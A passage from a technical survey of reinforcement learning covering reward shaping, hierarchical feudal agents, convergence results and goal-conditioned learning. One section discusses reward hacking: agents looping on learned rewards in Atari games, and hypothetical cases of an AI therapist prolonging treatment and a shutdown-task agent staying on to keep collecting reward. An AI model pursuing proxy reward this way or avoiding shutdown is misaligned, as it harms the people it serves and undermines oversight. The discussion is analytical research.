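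Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that an agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Murphy notes that the proof covers agents that store their values in a table. For such an agent, further experience can correct the effect of a potential that makes a useless subgoal look valuable. The effect of an ordinary bonus doesn't fade in this way, because the agent receives the bonus again each time it reaches the subgoal.

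The method also works inside a hierarchy. *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gao and Toni, 2015) adds potentials to MAXQ and proves that the combined algorithm converges under certain conditions. Designing potentials for every level takes a lot of work, so *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single value function learned over subgoals as the potential.

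### What the guarantee leaves out

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested both kinds of bonus on two 9-by-9 grids, one with a wall and one with a line of lava. Each barrier had a single opening, and the agent could see only a small area around itself. Their naive bonus rewarded the agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank but did not penalize it when the distance grew. A round trip between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

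None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. With the same distance used as a potential, the agents reached success rates of 97% on the wall task and 61% on the lava task, compared with 100% and 76% without any bonus. The cancelling form therefore prevented the complete failure, but the straight-line distance did not help the agents.

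The shaping bonus also made the agent enter lava more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without the bonus. The potentials were negative and rose to zero at the goal, but the third condition requires lava to have a potential of zero too. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The bonuses still cancel over the whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but the learning algorithm responds to individual rewards long before it has learned this.

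A potential based on the shortest walkable path worked much better on the lava task, with a success rate of 93%. However, on the wall task with a smaller field of view, 3 of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned. None of the runs without a bonus did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. Their results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm with a single group of settings, but they show that an agent can fail to learn even when its bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

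### When a reward for the means gives the worst result

The optimal value of a state makes a good potential but can be a bad reward. Suppose the agent on the small grid received each cell's value as a reward every time it entered the cell. Starting from cell 2, it would get a return of about 9.5 by moving between cells 2 and 3 forever, but only 1.9 by going straight to the exit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small admixture of value in the reward can do this kind of damage. They judge a policy by its average task reward per step over the long run. The value V\*(s) of a state is the total reward that the best policy collects from there onward, after subtracting the best policy's long-run average from each step's reward. A substitute reward r̂ conflates reward and value if it satisfies:

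c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

Here r is the true reward and β is the degree of conflation, which is more than 0 and at most 1. With β = 1, the substitute is the value function. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the numbers, so they don't affect which policy is best.

Their example has three states and two actions, move and stay:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
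- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there, or move to the terminal goal with certainty.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent always returns to the common state on the next step.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at each goal. It receives a total reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there gets the worst possible average, −1.

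Now suppose the designer changes only the reward at the instrumental goal, from −1 to +1. The new reward is still only a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal.

| Policy | True average reward | Average with the changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 1 |

The changed reward makes the worst policy look best. To visit the terminal goal, the agent would have to give up a reward of 1 per step and then spend about 100 steps in the common state earning nothing. The problem disappears if the wait is short. With ε = 0.1, always moving earns 21 in every 12 steps, or 1.75 per step, so the agent continues to the terminal goal. For M = 20, the best policy under the changed reward switches at ε = 1/19.

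In this case, the instrumental goal's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's value is about 19.8 higher. The reward of +1 therefore corresponds to a degree of conflation of about 0.10, which is above the level of about 0.06 at which the policy switches from best to worst.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem generalises this result within the three-state example. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best for the substitute reward has a true average of −1. But when M and ε are fixed, as in the calculation above, the agent still behaves correctly if the degree of conflation is low enough.

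Marklund and colleagues concentrate on conflation in rewards learned from human choices, though hand-written subgoal bonuses are another source. In a common method, a person compares short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function that explains the choices by the rewards within each clip. But people may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. If they choose according to reward plus the value of the final state, and each comparison is between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. This result assumes unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, such a reward leads to the worst average for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

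The example depends on the environment having some high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and some high-value states that it can visit often but that give rewards well below average. Marklund and colleagues find both kinds of state in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could collect the learned reward there at every step, while completing the level would have ended the game.

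Something similar happened in the game Private Eye, where the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window. It received learned reward for this but no game points, because scoring required jumping up to catch the suspect.

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist could keep setting a patient easy exercises, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. An agent whose task is to shut down could stay on to keep collecting reward for steps towards shutting down.

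Marklund and colleagues say their main theorem covers only the three-state example and leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two Atari games make it plausible that the mechanism occurs outside the example, but they don't show how common the two properties are.

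### Finding a leak

The most direct check is to record the task reward from each time the manager calls a subtask until the end of the episode, and compare the average with the manager's prediction. In the doorway example, the manager predicts +5 but the recorded average is −5, and the difference of 10 equals the pseudo-reward. Some leaks are obvious without this comparison. In the taxi task, for example, no state can be worth more than 20, so any higher value must be wrong.

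Inaccurate learning can also make values too high. To tell it apart from a leak, the designer can freeze the worker's policy, double the pseudo-reward, and let the manager's values settle again. The values should stay the same, because the worker's behaviour and the task rewards haven't changed. With the leak, the value of the doorway route would rise from +5 to +15. If the worker weren't frozen, the new pseudo-reward could change its behaviour, and therefore the true value of its subtask.

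If the bonus is part of the main reward, the designer can check whether it cancels around loops. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that, without discounting, a potential leaves the total reward around any loop unchanged. The bonuses around a loop should therefore add up to zero. With discounting, the bonuses around a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s should add up to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). The designer can run this check on recorded behaviour whenever the agent returns to an earlier state. Complete episodes that start in the same state should also have the same discounted total of bonuses. If they don't, the potential may not be zero at the end of every episode.

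For bonuses that are not meant to cancel, it helps to calculate the most the agent could collect by never finishing. The blog post *Goal Hijacking* gives an upper limit equal to the largest bonus per step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 per step could be worth up to 5, far more than a goal reward of 1. The real total may be much lower if the agent can't earn the bonus at every step, so the designer should also calculate what the agent would earn by staying at each rewarded subgoal or returning to it repeatedly. In the three-state example, the agent would earn 1 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and 0.21 for completing the task, so the designer can see the problem before training.

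Loops in the agent's behaviour are weaker evidence. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how often a trained agent revisited a state within an episode. This happened in nearly every episode with the naive bonus, but also in 41% of episodes with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view, even though those bonuses cancelled correctly. A designer who can observe only behaviour needs a more specific test, such as making the subgoal useless and checking whether the agent still goes there.

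## Deciding whether the worker sees the task reward

MAXQ-Q keeps pseudo-reward out of the values that a manager compares. A designer also has to decide whether the worker should receive any task reward. In MAXQ, the worker still receives the ordinary task reward for each move within a subtask. In the feudal design, the worker receives only pseudo-reward for carrying out the manager's commands.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

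Dayan and Hinton combine reward hiding, in which a manager rewards its worker only for obedience, with information hiding. A worker receives its manager's command, but not the command its manager received from above. The manager observes whether the worker succeeded and what penalties it incurred, but not how it carried out the command.

The command becomes part of the worker's state, so the worker learns a value Q(s, command, a) instead of Q(s, a). The same move from the same place can then have a high value under "go east" and a low one under "go south". The commands have no meaning at the start of training and acquire it as the worker learns which actions earn reward under each of them.

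Information hiding keeps the tables small. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a mid-level manager has four smaller regions below it and can receive five commands from above, so it has to learn what to do in 20 situations. If it also knew the command its own manager had received, there could be 100. Dayan and Hinton admit that a worker with this knowledge could sometimes bypass its manager and do better. But if every level had such knowledge, each table would be as large as the one for the whole problem.

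Dayan and Hinton also update a manager's values only when every level below it has followed its orders. Otherwise, if a manager ordered "east" but the untrained worker wandered south and found the goal, the manager would wrongly learn that ordering "east" leads to the goal. With this rule, the system at first learns from the bottom up. Once the workers are competent, the top levels learn quickly because they have far fewer states to distinguish.

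### The maze with a moving goal

The main experiment used a 32-by-32 maze with a barrier. Dayan and Hinton repeatedly divided the maze into quarters, down to single cells, and assigned a manager to each region. The top manager could only order a search of the whole maze, and the lowest level could only move north, south, east or west. The levels between could use all five commands. If a worker received an impossible command, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region, a time limit had to end the attempt.

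The feudal system started slowly but then overtook ordinary Q-learning. In tests on mazes of different sizes, it overtook Q-learning after fewer rounds of training when the task was more complex.

Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The feudal system was again slow at first, because it had to learn not to search the old location, but then it explored efficiently. Its workers could still carry out commands such as "go east" because their reward for doing so had never depended on where the goal was. Ordinary Q-learning had learned only how to reach the old goal.

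The division into regions also caused some detours. In Dayan and Hinton's 8-by-8 maze, the agent learned to go north from one cell although south would be better. A manager gives the same command for every cell in a small region, even if the best direction differs between them. Dayan and Hinton consider this loss of detail a serious concern, because what happens next can depend on the exact cell, and a manager without that information may be unable to solve the task at all.

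### Why a blind worker can learn faster

A blind worker can learn while its manager is still making bad choices. Suppose the cup-fetching robot has an untrained manager that picks one of four doors at random, and only one door has a cup behind it. A worker that learns from task reward alone earns nothing at the other three doors, however well it walked there. A blind worker earns its subgoal reward for reaching whichever door the manager picks, so it can already reach the right one by the time the manager learns which door that is.

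Hiding the task reward from the worker also separates failures to choose the right subgoal from failures to reach it. If the manager chooses the wrong door and the robot reaches it, only the manager has to change. A worker that shared the task reward could learn from the same episode to avoid walking to doors.

The drawback is that the worker has to practise every command its manager might give, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore expect the method to be very inefficient for some tasks and more useful when the tasks can change.

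### A penalty that the worker cannot see

A worker that doesn't see the task reward also ignores task penalties on the way to its subgoal. Suppose it receives a pseudo-reward of 0.9 for reaching the subgoal, as at cell 3 of the small grid, and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. One path takes 4 steps, but the second step enters a cell with a task reward of −50. Another path takes 6 steps and avoids that cell.

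| Path | Discounted pseudo-reward | Discounted task reward | Total if task reward has weight 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, through the penalty | 0.656 | −45 | 0.521 |
| 6 steps, clean | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The blind worker takes the short path because its value is 0.656, compared with 0.531 for the clean path. The designer can reverse this choice by adding a small fraction of the task reward to the worker's own reward. The two paths are equal at a weight of 0.125 / 45, or about 0.003, and any larger weight makes the clean path better. Such a small weight is enough because the penalty is 50. With a penalty of 5, the weight would have to be ten times as high.

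Too high a weight can make the worker abandon the subgoal. Suppose there is also an exit one move from the start, which gives a task reward of 5 and ends the episode. The manager chooses the subgoal because a reward of 20 lies beyond it, but the worker's subtask ends at the subgoal, so the worker's return doesn't include the 20. With a weight above about 0.106, the exit gives the worker a higher return than the clean path, so the worker takes the exit. The safe range in this example is therefore 0.003 to 0.106. A designer who doesn't know the sizes of the rewards in advance can't calculate such a range.

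The manager can sometimes avoid the penalty without any change to the worker. It receives the task reward, so it learns that this command leads to a penalty of 50. If it can set a subgoal halfway along the clean path, and the quickest way there bypasses the penalised cell, even a worker that doesn't see the task reward will avoid the penalty. However, the manager then has to choose subgoals more often and in more detail, which loses part of the benefit of the hierarchy.

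Adding a little task reward doesn't prevent decoupling either. If the reward of 20 beyond the subgoal disappears, a worker that gives task reward a weight of 0.003 still earns 0.531 for walking to the subgoal, so it still goes. The added reward has changed the worker's route, but only the manager can stop it from going.

### FeUdal Networks and the mixed reward

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) brought the feudal design to deep learning. Its manager and worker are neural networks that learn from images. The manager sets goals as directions in a space of learned features, such as "more of this and less of that", rather than as points to reach. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the features in some direction than reach an arbitrary point. A direction, such as swimming up for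 air in the submarine game Seaquest, can also be useful in many situations.

The worker's pseudo-reward measures how well its recent movement matches the goals it received:

rᴵ = average over the last c steps of cos(change in features since that step, goal set at that step)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the goal is (1, 0) and the features change by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. In the experiments, c was 10.

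The manager learns only from the task reward. Training shifts its goal towards the direction in which the features moved if the next c steps turn out better than predicted, and away from that direction if they turn out worse. No error signal passes from the worker's network into the manager's goals, because that could turn the goals into arbitrary internal codes.

Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding by having the worker maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the discounted task reward, Rᴵ is the discounted pseudo-reward and α is between 0 and 1. They then removed parts of the design one at a time. An agent whose worker was trained on pseudo-reward alone did worse than the full agent but better than the other altered versions they compared it with, including one that had no pseudo-reward and trained the manager's output directly through the worker's actions. These results suggest that both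 rewards helped.

The best mixture depended on the game. Scores rose with α on Gravitar and Amidar, but the best value was below 1 on some other games. These weights don't show which reward had more influence, because the agent can earn pseudo-reward at almost every step, while task reward is rare in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge.

In 2017, the feudal agent outperformed an LSTM agent, whose network has memory but no hierarchy, on some hard games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the feudal agent finished the first room in fewer than 200 million observations and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 million observations to finish the same room. On Frostbite, the best feudal agent outscored the others by a factor of seven. But the LSTM agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that long-term planning matters little in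 Seaquest and Breakout.

The mixed reward makes these successes harder to interpret, because a worker that receives the task reward might learn the task largely without the manager. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* and say that FeUdal Networks showed no clear benefit over the LSTM agent. Their claim about the benefit seems too harsh given the scores on Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. The version with pseudo-reward alone also answers part of the objection, because its worker could learn about the task only through the manager's goals.

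Some later designs also give workers both task reward and pseudo-reward. Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023), in *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, control simulated walking robots with three levels, from a manager for the whole body down to workers for the joints. They add task reward at every level because they expect the lower levels to settle on poor behaviour if they receive only pseudo-reward. Their published comparison removes the pseudo-reward instead. On a two-legged walker, this lowered average performance and made training more likely to get stuck on poor gaits such as jumping. The result supports using pseudo-reward, but it doesn't show how much the task reward contributed.

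### Director's blind worker

Hafner and colleagues built an agent called Director partly to test whether a worker that doesn't see the task reward could succeed across many kinds of task. Director learns a world model, a network that predicts how its situation will change, and trains both the manager and the worker on sequences of steps predicted by the model. Every 8 steps, the manager chooses a goal that specifies values for all 1,024 of the model's features. To make this choice manageable, another network compresses the features into a short code, and the manager picks a code. The manager learns from the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, while the worker learns only from how similar its state is to the goal.

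The similarity measure is a modified cosine. For a goal g and the state s that the worker reaches, the reward is:

(g / m) · (s / m), where m is the larger of the two lengths

Ordinary cosine similarity ignores length, so a worker aiming for (2, 0) would receive the full reward of 1 at (1, 0). With Director's measure, it receives only 0.5 there and must reach (2, 0) to receive 1.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on two sets of tasks with sparse reward. In the first, a four-legged robot with a camera had to find a fixed spot in a maze and was rewarded only while touching it. Director solved all four mazes, while DreamerV2, a non-hierarchical agent with a similar world model, solved only the smallest. In the second, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and was rewarded only after completing the whole sequence. Director learned this with up to six pads. An exploration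 method without a hierarchy struggled with five and failed completely with six.

These results show that a worker can solve long tasks without task reward. But neither set contains anything like the cell with a penalty of 50, so a bad route could delay the blind worker but couldn't take away reward it already had.

Hafner and colleagues also compared the blind worker with one that received the task reward at half the weight of the goal reward. They used standard benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots, most of which need little long-term planning. The blind worker learned many of these tasks but fell short of DreamerV2 on some. Adding task reward closed that gap. They explain that task reward lets the worker fill in details that the manager's goals are too coarse to specify. They had expected the task reward to matter more than it did.

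Director's manager can also pass information about the task reward down through its goals. In one 3D maze, collecting the reward object teleports the agent, and the manager learned to set the teleport animation as the goal. In the survival game Crafter, its goals showed higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory display, and in Pong they showed a higher score on the screen. Such goals give the worker an incentive to do well at the task, even though it never receives the task reward. This helps explain why hiding the task reward from the worker hurt performance so little in these games. The manager can pass on this information only if the world model represents the score or some other sign of success, so it could not convey a penalty that leaves no visible trace.

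### Dividing the reward among several workers

In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) apply reward hiding to teams of workers that act at the same time. They compare the manager's position to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party must set incentives so that another acts on its behalf.

In Ahilan and Dayan's first task, a speaker can see which landmark is the target but can't move, so it has to direct a listener that can move but doesn't know the target. The usual approach rewards both for how close the listener gets to the target, so they have to work out a shared language while learning everything else. Ahilan and Dayan instead make the speaker a manager, whose message names a landmark, and the listener its worker. The worker gets more reward the closer it is to the named landmark, even if that landmark is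 the wrong one.

They compared this with two methods that use a shared reward. DDPG trains each agent separately, while MADDPG uses the observations and actions of all agents during training. The scores are based on negative distances, so numbers nearer zero are better:

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
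| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener and three landmarks, reward hiding gave no advantage over MADDPG. An advantage appeared as the number of landmarks or listeners grew, because a shared reward then gives less information about what any one agent did right. The comparison also favours the feudal team because Ahilan and Dayan decided in advance which message refers to which landmark, while the other teams had to discover a code. They therefore limit their claim to cases where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

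The feudal team also needed help at the start. An untrained worker fails at most commands, and Ahilan and Dayan expect a manager that learns from those failures to undervalue the harder subgoals and possibly stop setting them. They therefore trained the worker for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, and made the manager repeat each message for 8 steps so that the worker had time to act. Dayan and Hinton's rule of learning only from obeyed commands addresses the same problem, but it can make a command that succeeds one time in ten look as good as one that always succeeds, because the failures don't count.

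The second task suggests a compromise in which the workers see only part of the task reward. Three workers have to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue ones, but only the manager can see the colours. Ahilan and Dayan penalised the workers, but not the manager, for collisions between workers, so each worker balanced obeying the manager against the risk of a collision. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team, and the teams with a shared reward collided over four times as often as the feudal team.

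A designer could treat the cell with the penalty of 50 in the same way, by giving the worker the costs of its own route but not the rewards for the task. The worker would then avoid the cell but ignore the tempting exit. The designer must be able to separate the two kinds of reward, which isn't possible when the environment gives only a single score.

### Training both levels at different speeds

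When both levels learn at once, each changes the other's problem. A command to go to the door might fail nine times in ten at the start of training and succeed nearly every time later, which makes the manager's old experience misleading. The worker's problem also changes as the manager sets different goals.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved in 2023 that feudal Q-learning can still converge. They showed that Q-learning works in a changing environment as long as the environment eventually settles (AIhub, *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning*, 2024). The manager's environment settles because the worker's learning does. In their setting, however, the worker's problem doesn't depend on the manager's policy.

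Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal in October 2026, allow each level to affect the other. The manager sets a goal every T steps, and each level keeps its own table:

- After every step, the worker shifts its estimate towards its own reward plus the discounted value of its best next action.
- After every T steps, the manager shifts its estimate towards the task reward from those steps plus the discounted value of its best next goal.

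The proof depends on the sizes of these shifts. Both shrink during training, but the manager's shrink faster, so the ratio of the manager's step size to the worker's approaches zero. In the experiments, the worker's step size falls roughly as n^−0.6 and the manager's as n^−0.8, where n is the number of updates. The ratio therefore falls roughly as n^−0.2, which is 0.1 after 100,000 updates, apart from a constant factor. As the ratio shrinks, the manager becomes almost fixed on the timescale of the worker's learning, so the worker has in effect finished adapting to it before it changes much.

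The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that there are finitely many states, actions and goals. Both levels must keep trying every choice while gradually favoring the best one, and their policies must change smoothly as their values change. The common epsilon-greedy rule, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random, fails this last condition because a tiny change in value can switch its choice. Under these assumptions and one further technical condition, both tables stay bounded and converge with probability 1. Each level's policy ends up being the best one for its own reward, given the other level's policy. The proof covers tables, so it doesn't extend to agents such as Director that use neural networks.

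Manenti and Iannelli describe the end point as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. They also call it a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader (here, the manager) makes its best choice knowing that a follower will respond in its own interest. This second description looks less secure, because their proof assumes that the leader's best choice is also its best reply to the follower's final policy. In games generally, a leader can sometimes do better by committing to a choice that isn't its best reply.

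### Experiments with the worker's share of task reward

Manenti and Iannelli tested the method on a grid of rooms where the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward and earns task reward for reaching a green tile. After about 886 episodes, it consistently collected a total reward of 49 per episode, the same as ordinary Q-learning. Making the manager learn faster sped up overall learning, but when it learned too fast, the agent failed to reach the best policy. This fits the theory, which requires the worker to adapt before the manager.

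They then gave the worker its usual goal reward plus ζ times the task reward, so with ζ = 0 the worker doesn't see the task reward. The agent converged faster with a positive ζ than with ζ = 0. On this grid the task reward is never negative, so the experiment measures how much the extra signal speeds up learning. It doesn't test whether the worker avoids harm on the way to a goal, or whether a high ζ makes it abandon the manager's goals for a smaller reward.

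A third experiment moved the goal, as Dayan and Hinton had done. Manenti and Iannelli put the green tile in a different room, stopped the worker from exploring and let the manager learn again. The pretrained agent took about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent that started from scratch, and it reached a higher reward. But it had already trained for 5,000 episodes on the first goal, so it needed more experience in total. The method is therefore useful only if the first task was worth learning anyway or if more tasks follow.

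### A stable result can still be a bad one

Convergence means that learning stabilizes. How well the agent then does at the task depends on what the designer rewards the worker for, and Manenti and Iannelli leave that choice open.

The cell with the penalty shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the manager can either send the blind worker to the subgoal, after which the agent collects a task reward of 60, or leave it where it is and earn nothing. The worker always takes the short path, so sending it earns −50 + 60 = 10, ignoring the manager's discounting. The manager keeps sending it because 10 is better than 0, and the worker keeps taking the short path because that gives it 0.656, compared with 0.531 for the clean one. The two levels are in equilibrium, and the agent earns 10 on every trip when it could earn 60.

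A Stackelberg equilibrium gives the same result. The manager gets the most it can from a worker that maximises its own reward, which is 10 with these two commands. Dietterich's two-door example has the same problem: each subtask was optimal for its own reward, but the robot still took the worse route. More training won't help, because each level is already acting optimally for its own reward. If the designer gives task reward a weight slightly above 0.003 in the worker's reward, the worker switches to the clean path, and the equilibrium with the same two commands is worth 60.

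In Manenti and Iannelli's version, the worker can also have an incentive to ignore its goal. Its sum of future pseudo-rewards includes those it receives after the manager changes the goal, so it can gain by ending up in places where the manager tends to set easy goals. If the current goal is far away and leads to more hard ones, the worker may do better by ignoring it and waiting in one of those places. Director removes this incentive by cutting the worker's training experience at each change of goal and estimating later rewards as if the goal had stayed the same.

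## Training a worker to reach any goal

Dietterich's taxi has a short, fixed list of subtasks, so it can learn separate values for each. A manager such as Director's can choose from far more goals than a worker could practise one at a time. The usual solution is to give the worker a single value function with the goal as an extra input, so practice on one goal helps with others.

### Values that depend on a goal

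Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after every trip. Kaelbling's agent has no reward function. It stores an estimate DG(s, a, g) of how many steps it needs to get from state s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the action leads to state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

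DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) × DG(s, a, g) + α × [ 1 + lowest DG in s′ for goal g ]

If the best estimate from s′ is 3 steps, for example, the estimate for s moves towards 4.

The same move can update the estimates for every other goal, because its outcome doesn't depend on where the robot was trying to go. A robot that drives east towards the kitchen also learns something about how to reach the office. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reports that this rule needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning when goals changed. The drawback is that the table can get large. A grid of 500 cells with four moves needs a million entries if every cell can be a goal.

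*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) replaced the table with a neural network that estimates V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. Each goal has its own reward and discount factor. In the simplest version, the worker gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise. The discount factor also serves as the stopping rule, because it drops to 0 at the goal and so excludes any later rewards.

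On the three-cell grid with γ = 0.9, the values for the goal "cell 3" are V(2, 3) = 1 and V(1, 3) = 0.9. For the goal "cell 1", they are V(2, 1) = 1 and V(3, 1) = 0.9. These values don't depend on the task reward at the lower exit.

In one design by Schaul and colleagues, one half of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers, the other half does the same for the goal, and the network combines the two lists to estimate the value. Goals with similar lists get similar values, so the network can estimate values for goals it never trained on. In a small grid with deadly lava, a network trained on half of the possible goals also gave useful policies for the other half.

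New goals in an unfamiliar area were much harder. In a four-room grid, Schaul and colleagues trained the network on goals in three rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The network scored 24%, where 0% matches random moves and 100% matches the best policy. In these tests it learned from correct values the researchers supplied. When it had to learn from its own estimates, training could become unstable, though the network still generalised well if it had seen about a quarter of the state–goal pairs.

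### Relabeling a failed attempt

A goal input doesn't help a worker that never reaches its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of bits that the agent must turn into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. The reward is −1 until the string matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so in practice the agent only receives −1. But every failed attempt shows how to reach the string it ended on.

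Their method, hindsight relabeling, uses this information in four steps:

1. Choose a goal and run the worker for one episode.
2. Store each move with that goal and the reward it earned.
3. Store extra copies of each move, replacing the goal with a state that the worker reached later in the episode. Recalculate the reward for the new goal.
4. Train the value function on a random sample of all the stored moves, and repeat.

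Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor and has to reach cell 6, but its time runs out at cell 4. Each move has a reward of −1, or 0 if it reaches the goal, and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at −10, the value of receiving −1 forever. The learning target for a move is its reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next cell, or just the reward if the move reaches the goal. For simplicity, the robot updates the last move first, and each target replaces the old estimate.

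| Move | Reward, goal 6 | Target, goal 6 | Reward, goal 4 | Target, goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −2.71 |
| 1 → 2 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1.9 |
| 2 → 3 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 → 4 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original goal, every target equals the existing estimate, so the robot learns nothing. Under the new goal, it learns a route to cell 4 from every cell it passed. It still has no route to cell 6, but a network that generalises across goals may now also assign a higher value to moving right when the goal is cell 6.

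The original actions aimed at a different goal, so the method needs a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists further assumptions. The commanded goal must not change how the environment responds, and the program must be able to calculate the reward for any goal and identify which goal a state achieves. (Some hierarchical agents also relabel the manager's choices, but for a different reason.)

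### Results on robot arms and current benchmarks

Relabeling let Andrychowicz and colleagues' agent solve the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. They then tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. A standard learning algorithm failed at all three. An exploration bonus helped only a little, and only with sliding. With relabeling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly.

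Relabeling worked best when the new goals were states from later in the same episode, with four or eight relabeled copies per move. This was the only rule for choosing goals that came close to solving the sliding task. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but with these the arm failed at every task, with or without relabeling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

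Half of the training episodes for lifting started with the box already in the gripper, which made the task easier to learn. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this head start, relabeling alone always failed on one of the tasks, apparently lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. On a physical robot, their lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after they retrained it with random errors in the measured positions.

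Much current work uses OGBench, a benchmark from 2025 in which the worker learns only from fixed recordings. Its tasks include navigating long mazes, moving several objects and solving puzzles. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that the recordings don't demonstrate the test tasks, so the worker has to combine parts of different recordings.

Results still vary widely by method and task. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on five tasks in one large maze, with average success rates from 4% to 71%. One method succeeded on every attempt at the third task but on none at the second.

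Hierarchy can help a lot here. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compare HIQL, a hierarchical method, with GCIQL, which has no hierarchy. On one large maze, HIQL reached 91% of its goals and GCIQL reached 34%. When the worker had to join up shorter recorded routes, the success rates were 67% for HIQL and 7% for GCIQL.

### One value function for every task

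The reward for a relabeled goal depends only on the state and the goal, not on who set the goal or why. In the corridor example, nobody had asked the worker to reach cell 4. The learned value therefore measures how easily the worker can reach a goal, not whether reaching it is useful. The cup-fetching robot would give the kitchen door the same value whether there was a cup behind it, someone had already taken the cup, or the robot was supposed to be watering plants.

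Designers want this independence because it lets them reuse the worker when the task changes, as Dayan and Hinton did when they moved the goal in their maze. But a worker that doesn't receive the task reward will keep heading for a useless door until the manager gives it a different goal.

However, this doesn't give the worker a lasting preference for the door. With rewards of −1 and 0, consider a worker in cell 2 of the small grid:

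| Goal input | Value of moving up | Value of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | −1.9 | 0 |
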